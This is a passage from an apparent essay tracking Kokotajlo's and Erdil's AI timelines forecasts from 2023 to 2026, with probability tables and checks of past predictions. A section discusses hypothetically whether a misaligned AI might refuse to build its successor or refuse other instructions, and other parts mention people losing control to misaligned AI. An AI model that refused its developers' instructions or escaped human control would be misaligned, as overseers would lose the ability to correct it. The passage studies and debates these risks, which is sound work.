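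TasteVal, published three months later, casts doubt on part of this advice. On a fixed problem with a clear score, AI already chooses experiments more efficiently than the experts did, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The shadow evaluations support the rest, because the agents most needed a person when deciding whether an answer was good enough or whether to start again.

The condition in Narayanan's argument also limits how much either test can count against it. If agents learned to do open-ended research and progress then accelerated sharply, he could say that the discontinuity had arrived and that the framework had been right until then. Someone could accept everything he says about how technology spreads and still expect an intelligence explosion in 2028.

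## Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, 2023 and 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil argued about AI timelines in November 2023 and again in November 2026. The target dates for several of their early forecasts have passed, and the second exchange shows how much each man's views had changed.

In 2023 Kokotajlo worked on a capabilities team at OpenAI, and Erdil studied AI trends at Epoch AI. Erdil later co-founded Mechanize, which aimed to enable "the full automation of the economy", according to its announcement, quoted in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*. By 2026 Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo was at the AI Futures Project, outside the industry.

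### Three medians in 2023

The first exchange was *AI Timelines*, a written discussion in which Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra typed messages to one another for three hours while Oliver Habryka moderated. Their main question was when AI would be able to replace 99 per cent of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Each is about three times the one before, as Erdil pointed out in the 2025 debate that Epoch AI recorded.

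The question was about what AI could do, so slow adoption does not explain Erdil's 40-year estimate. He did also expect adoption to be slow. He thought even perfect digital copies of a productive person would take a few years, perhaps a decade, to transform the economy, because people would not start using them at once.

Cotra and Kokotajlo based their shorter forecasts on estimates of how much computing power advanced AI would need and when companies would have it, treating better algorithms as savings of computing power. Erdil gave this approach an even chance of capturing most of what mattered, and said that if he trusted it fully, his forecast would be close to Cotra's. If the model was missing something important, he saw no other clear route to such AI.

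Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives an 85 per cent chance of success within 40 years. Erdil's overall chance was 50 per cent, so with even odds that the model is right, his chance if it is wrong must be 15 per cent (0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 15 = 50). Doubting the model can therefore triple a median without any disagreement about chips or algorithms. It also produces a very long tail. Erdil put a third of his probability more than 75 years away and a fifth more than 175.

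Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil replied that his median reflected the betting odds he would accept on intuition. This answer was candid but gave Kokotajlo nothing specific to argue against.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how to apply Hofstadter's law, which holds that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for the law. Erdil allowed for surprises by multiplying his estimate, as he would for any technology, whereas Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a project step by step, but not when they extend a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of the decades-long trend in computer chips to be safe. He did apply the correction to his shortest scenarios. He could easily imagine the milestone being reached in 2025,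 so he doubled the wait and got 2027.

His argument is sound for chip prices. It is less convincing for the step from computing power to a working AI employee, because forecasters had no trend to extend there and had to imagine how the pieces would fit together.

### Grizzly bears and virtual engineers

Much of the dialogue was about transfer learning, which Erdil debated again with Barnett in 2025. Cotra pointed out that humans evolved to hunt on the savannah and can run companies with the same brains. Neither she nor Erdil expected AI to become capable of this kind of transfer within a few years. This was a main reason Erdil expected little acceleration, and he cited reports that GPT-4 could not play noughts and crosses.

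Cotra thought AI could speed up AI research without it. She compared future AI engineers to grizzly bears, which catch salmon by instinct. Developers could train a system on the coding and research skills they wanted, even if it remained worse than people at learning anything new. She expected its weaknesses to cause many small delays, which was partly why her median was later than Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo thought that OpenAI could make algorithmic progress ten times faster with a remote engineer that thought at ten times human speed. Cotra replied that "10x is a lot", and expected systems that looked like engineers to produce much less than that at first. Kokotajlo later moved towards her view, since practically unlimited coding labour in *AI 2027* makes progress only four times as fast.

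Kokotajlo had assumed that at least one company would enthusiastically take the fastest route to advanced AI. During the dialogue, he also conceded that he had underestimated both the tedious work involved and the companies' lack of conviction. He thought this added a few years at most.

Cotra noticed that their remaining disagreement would be hard to argue about. She gave Kokotajlo's scenario, or anything faster, a 25 per cent chance, and he gave it 50. By Bayes' rule, evidence three times as likely if he was right as if he was wrong would move her from 25 to 50 per cent. Two people can easily differ by that much because of things they have read or half remember, which neither may be able to identify.

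### Six stages to superintelligence

Near the end, Kokotajlo described a sequence of events and asked how the others' forecasts would change at each stage. All three estimated the chance of AGI by 2027.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
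| Late 2024: it becomes a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some unfamiliar games decently | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions treat it as a co-worker, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: it does basically all the research at the company that built it | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Late 2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

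Erdil's jump from 30 to 95 per cent multiplies his odds by about 44. The same stage roughly doubles the odds for each of the others. Cotra was surprised, because AI that could do research might still fail at everything else. Erdil said he had taken the stage to mean AI that could do nearly all the work of running an AI company. If AI could automate only the research, which he did not expect, he might raise his forecast slightly or not at all.

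This exchange was more useful than many hours of general argument. The numbers showed that three people had read the same sentence differently, and that Erdil and Cotra disagreed about whether AI could master research before it mastered ordinary work. Kokotajlo's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on that being possible.

Kokotajlo ran the exercise several more times. Participants told him that having to write out their own median future was more valuable than the discussion, so later versions focused on the writing. *AI 2027* uses the same method at much greater length.

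### How the early forecasts turned out

Erdil had also described his own median scenario. In it, training runs would grow to between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ operations within five to ten years and then become hard to enlarge. AI would be valuable in 2033, but the industry would resemble the technology industry of 2023. He gave two milestones that are easy to check.

| Forecast or scenario from the dialogue | Date given | Result |
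|---|---|---|
| Erdil: gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps 2028 | July 2025 |
| Erdil: an AI company earns about $30 billion a year | About 2033 | By July 2026 |
| Kokotajlo's scenario: people trust an agent with passwords and shopping | Late 2025 | Not reliable by December 2026 |
| Kokotajlo's scenario: AI researchers are about twice as productive | Late 2025 | Roughly true of progress at Anthropic by autumn 2026 |
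| Kokotajlo's scenario: AI does nearly all AI research | Early 2026 | Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's by summer 2026 |
| Kokotajlo's scenario: superintelligence | Late 2026 | No |

Erdil's forecasts for both milestones were far too late. The Olympiad result took less than two years, not five. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion a year in revenue by July 2026, so at least one of them was earning $50 billion or more, seven years earlier than he predicted.

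Kokotajlo's scenario was too fast, but it was also about a year faster than his median forecast. It looks much more accurate if every stage is moved back a year, which would put December 2026 shortly after the stage at which researchers become twice as productive. He also imagined that the first model to automate research inside its company would refuse to help outsiders with machine learning. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 come close to this.

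Kokotajlo's main error was predicting that everyday assistants would be handling shopping and passwords by the time researchers doubled their productivity. The research gains came first. People who think AI can automate its own development before it can handle everyday tasks will find this encouraging. Erdil had not expected this combination and had said it might not change his mind.

Erdil and Kokotajlo identified a better test over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, had many ideas for machine learning experiments. In a comment on the dialogue by Cotra and colleagues, he asked when AI would be able to replace the engineers he would need, leaving him to design the experiments and interpret the results. He thought this would probably happen within four years, while Erdil thought it probably would not happen within fifteen. Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position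 if it happened within four years, and Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it did not.

Kokotajlo seems to have won this one early, since a coding agent wrote all the code for TasteVal's experts, and CRUX's agents ran their experiments with hardly any technical help. The remaining doubt is whether someone who cannot read code would notice an agent's serious mistake. TasteVal's experts were better able to notice one than Kokotajlo would be.

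### The reviews of early 2025

In early 2025 a reader compared Erdil's median world with what had happened so far and concluded that AI was progressing much faster than Erdil had projected. OpenAI had $4 billion in revenue in 2024, and AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year, so a simple extrapolation gave more than $30 billion in 2026.

Erdil largely agreed. Progress in mathematics and revenue had been two or three times as fast as he expected, and the revenue impressed him most. But he thought agency, executive function and coherence over long tasks had improved at about the rate he had predicted. He therefore cut his median for complete automation of remote jobs from 40 years away to 30, which moved the date from the early 2060s to about 2055. Mathematics or revenue alone would have suggested a much larger cut.

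This update was reasonable because he had said beforehand which abilities he thought were holding AI back. But it depended on those abilities continuing to improve slowly, and the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI could complete soon put that in doubt.

Cotra's forecast moved for nearly the opposite reason. She had not expected agents to handle one-hour programming tasks until about 2026, but they were improving almost twice as fast. She had also expected that by then an agent would book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it, which had not happened. She told Kokotajlo that if both abilities had arrived, her timelines would have been the same as his.

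Kokotajlo's forecast was still 2027. He thought research agents had improved faster than he expected in 2024, but that companies were releasing large new models more slowly. He predicted that by the end of 2025 AI might write machine learning papers that were often buggy and almost always unimportant, and that AI companies would dismiss the idea of letting it run experiments unsupervised. He thought it would be able to do the work properly perhaps two years later. CRUX's rejected papers from summer 2026 resemble the papers he predicted, though they came a few months late. His prediction that AI would do the work properly is not due until the end of 2027.

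### The conversation in November 2026

Erdil and Kokotajlo had opportunities to exchange views before their next recorded conversation. The trading firm Jane Street announced an October 2026 panel with Erdil, Kokotajlo, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla. The firm said in a sponsor's note in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) that it had hosted a debate on the same subject between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson in 2011.

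The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together on 27 November. He had expected a debate, but writes that they agreed on far more than he anticipated. According to his summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), both thought that civilisation needed a plan for a transformation that might come soon, regardless of whose estimate of its probability was better.

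Patel was not neutral either. Three days earlier, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) had repeated that he expected superintelligence by 2030. Nobody in the conversation defended the normal-technology view, so the friendly tone is weak evidence of whether Narayanan or Kapoor would have agreed.

Erdil said he disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about a software-only explosion, in which he assumed that hardware and the supply of real data would stay roughly fixed. The gains would have to continue through many orders of magnitude, with perhaps ten years of progress in six months. That is a twentyfold speed-up, so a company already progressing at twice its historical rate would need to double its pace a little over three more times.

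He gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years because he did not think the evidence justified more. Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. He thought companies were slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029, and that progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. Once that happened, he expected the weaknesses that Erdil and others emphasised, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear relatively quickly.

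Erdil thinks poor data efficiency could be an obstacle to the loop, while Kokotajlo expects the loop to fix it. Both can be partly right. The AIs doing the research could find ways to learn from less data, but they would have to do so while they were still inefficient learners.

Erdil said he differed from Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, on the same point. Eleven days earlier, in *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) had reported Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Spread evenly over three years, Erdil's figure is about 3.5 to 7 per cent a year. The two estimates refer to different events, but Erdil still gave much lower odds than some people who took an explosion seriously.

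The conversation ended on whether AI research is verifiable. Verifiability is also the main difference between TasteVal's tasks and CRUX's. Erdil's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent should rise if most progress at AI companies turns out to come from work like TasteVal's tasks, and fall if most of it comes from work like writing an original paper.

### Would misaligned AI build its successor?

Kokotajlo and Erdil also discussed whether misalignment would slow down recursive self-improvement. The argument for a slowdown starts from the explosion proponents' own belief that alignment is hard. If it is, an AI system asked to build a more capable successor would risk creating one with different goals, as people do now, so the system might choose to slow down or refuse.

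A week after the conversation appeared, frmsaul (2026), in *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, expressed love for this argument but disagreed with it. One reply is that machines may have less demanding values than people. Humans are comfortable only within a narrow range of temperatures, and their values may be similarly narrow. Most people would think it terrible if everyone in the future were happy but lived exactly the same simulated life. An AI system might be content with a successor whose goals only roughly matched its own.

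The reply is strongest if the system does not look far ahead. If each generation keeps 95 per cent of its predecessor's goals, whatever that might mean in practice, the tenth successor keeps about 60 per cent of the original's (0.95¹⁰). A system that cared about the distant future would have reason to stop well before then. But the system may not get to decide, because its developer could train a more willing one and a rival company might already have one. Misalignment might therefore slow an explosion, but it is hardly something to rely on, especially since a system that refuses to build its successor may also refuse other instructions.

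In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 aligns its successor, and alignment might indeed be easier for a system that understands its own workings far better than its developers do.

### How AI will treat people, and whether to pause

Patel identified a second important disagreement, about how well future AI systems would treat people once the systems were far more numerous and capable. Kokotajlo and Erdil considered whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders, and how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice. The two camps in FRI's 2023 study had also disagreed about what goals advanced AI would have.

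Good behaviour today is real evidence, since developers could have ended up with systems that were hostile from the start. But because people can still correct today's systems or switch them off, it is weaker evidence of how a system would behave if they couldn't. Evidence about that situation is very hard to get safely.

Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that unless AI companies slowed down substantially, people would probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years, but that he did not think everyone would probably be dead.

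In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would delay advanced AI by no more than about a year, though he hoped for several. He now campaigns for a much longer delay. In his team's *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after about a decade of work on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely.

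Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The episode's subtitle gives a reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that began before the public saw the danger might lose support and end without having achieved much. On Kokotajlo's forecast, however, the demonstration that would convince people might come only months before they lost control. With a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an explosion in three years, waiting looks more defensible, though it is still a large gamble.

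They agreed that if superintelligence may require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China, whose signature it would need most.

The conversation also covered whether people were in denial about how good AI already was. A reader of Patel's essay on recursive self-improvement had given another reason for doubt. He used AI at work every day and wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel replied that he had himself argued for a year and a half that the models were less productive because they learned poorly. The reader's experience is good evidence about ordinary jobs, but it doesn't show how useful AI is inside the companies that develop it.

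### What moved

Whether the disagreement narrowed depends on how one measures it.

| | November 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's median | About 2063, for 99% of remote jobs | 2040, for full automation |
| Kokotajlo's median | About 2027, for 99% of remote jobs | 2027, for full automation of AI research |
| Gap in years | 36 | About 13 |
| Erdil's wait divided by Kokotajlo's | 10 | About 13 |
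| Chance in the next few years, Erdil and Kokotajlo | 6% and 50%, for AGI by 2027 | 10 to 20% and over 50%, for a software-only explosion within three years |

The gap between their dates shrank by almost two-thirds in calendar years, but the ratio between the times remaining did not shrink, because Kokotajlo's date was now only about a year away. The last row is the most useful for deciding how urgently to prepare. In 2023 Kokotajlo's odds were about 16 times Erdil's. In 2026, if Kokotajlo's probability was just above 50 per cent, his odds were between four and nine times Erdil's.

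The questions had also changed. In a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil said his 30 years was for AI that could do "literally everything" a remote worker does, which is harder than 99 per cent of jobs. "Full automation" in 2026 could also include physical work. If it does, his date for remote work alone is earlier than 2040, and he has moved further than the table shows. Kokotajlo now gives a date for automating AI research, which in his own scenario comes well before AI takes over most remote jobs, so his date for those jobs would be later. If asked the 2023 question again, the two men would probably give dates less than 13 years apart.

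Nearly all the net movement was Erdil's, but the chance he gave to something dramatic happening soon rose less than the change in his median suggests. In March 2025 he already gave a 15 per cent chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade. His new figure of 10 to 20 per cent is still an increase, because it is for an explosion, which is a more extreme event, and covers a shorter period. The distant part of his forecast changed more, as he now thought a long tail of slow outcomes was less likely.

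Erdil also moved roughly where he had said he would. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra described a hypothetical AI trained on platform games and visual novels that became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards timelines more like Cotra's. Her median was then about 2036 or 2037. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored near-perfectly on unfamiliar small games, and two months later Erdil's median was 2040. The games may not have caused the change, since revenue and long programming tasks had also grown quickly, but the sequence fits his stated conditions better than it fits persuasion by an opponent.

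It also fits Barnett's 2025 criticism that Erdil should anticipate his own next change of mind. The move from about 2063 to 2055 and then to 2040 weakens Erdil's reply that he had changed his mind too rarely to show a bias, though that is still only two changes.

Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI slipped to 2030 during 2025, then returned to near where it began. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that he had shortened his estimate of the doubling time for AI's coding task length from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, he also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. At a steady four-month doubling time, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

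His team then began to use the evidence that Erdil trusted most. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two ways to forecast automated coding, one based on AI company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. The team extrapolates the uplift minus one, so successive doublings from an uplift of 1.5 give 2, 3 and 5. Skeptics who prefer revenue to benchmarks can now check the forecast against data that both sides take seriously.

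The largest change came in November. After METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50 per cent chance that one would exist before 2029. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though in the summer they had judged that events overall were running slower than the scenario.

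That depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. At the low end of METR's range, AI's share would be only about 1.2 times, below the scenario's figure for early 2026. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their model may contain errors but think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

### Their predictions for 2027

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

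Erdil's predictions are bold for someone with a median of 2040. Steam sells games of every genre, so a single system that could beat them all would come close to the demonstration of transfer he called for in 2023, unless it needed a lot of practice on each. Folding laundry should also be hard for AI, according to his argument from Moravec's paradox. If both predictions come true on time, AI will have gained in about four years two of the abilities he once expected to take decades.

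Neither result would show that Erdil was wrong about an explosion, and Kokotajlo presumably expects AI to achieve both. The arrival of superintelligence would be a much better test of their views. Suppose Kokotajlo gives it a 50 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and Erdil gives it 7 per cent. Its arrival that year would shift the odds towards Kokotajlo's view by a factor of about seven, but a year without it would shift them towards Erdil's by a factor of less than two, leaving much of the disagreement unresolved.
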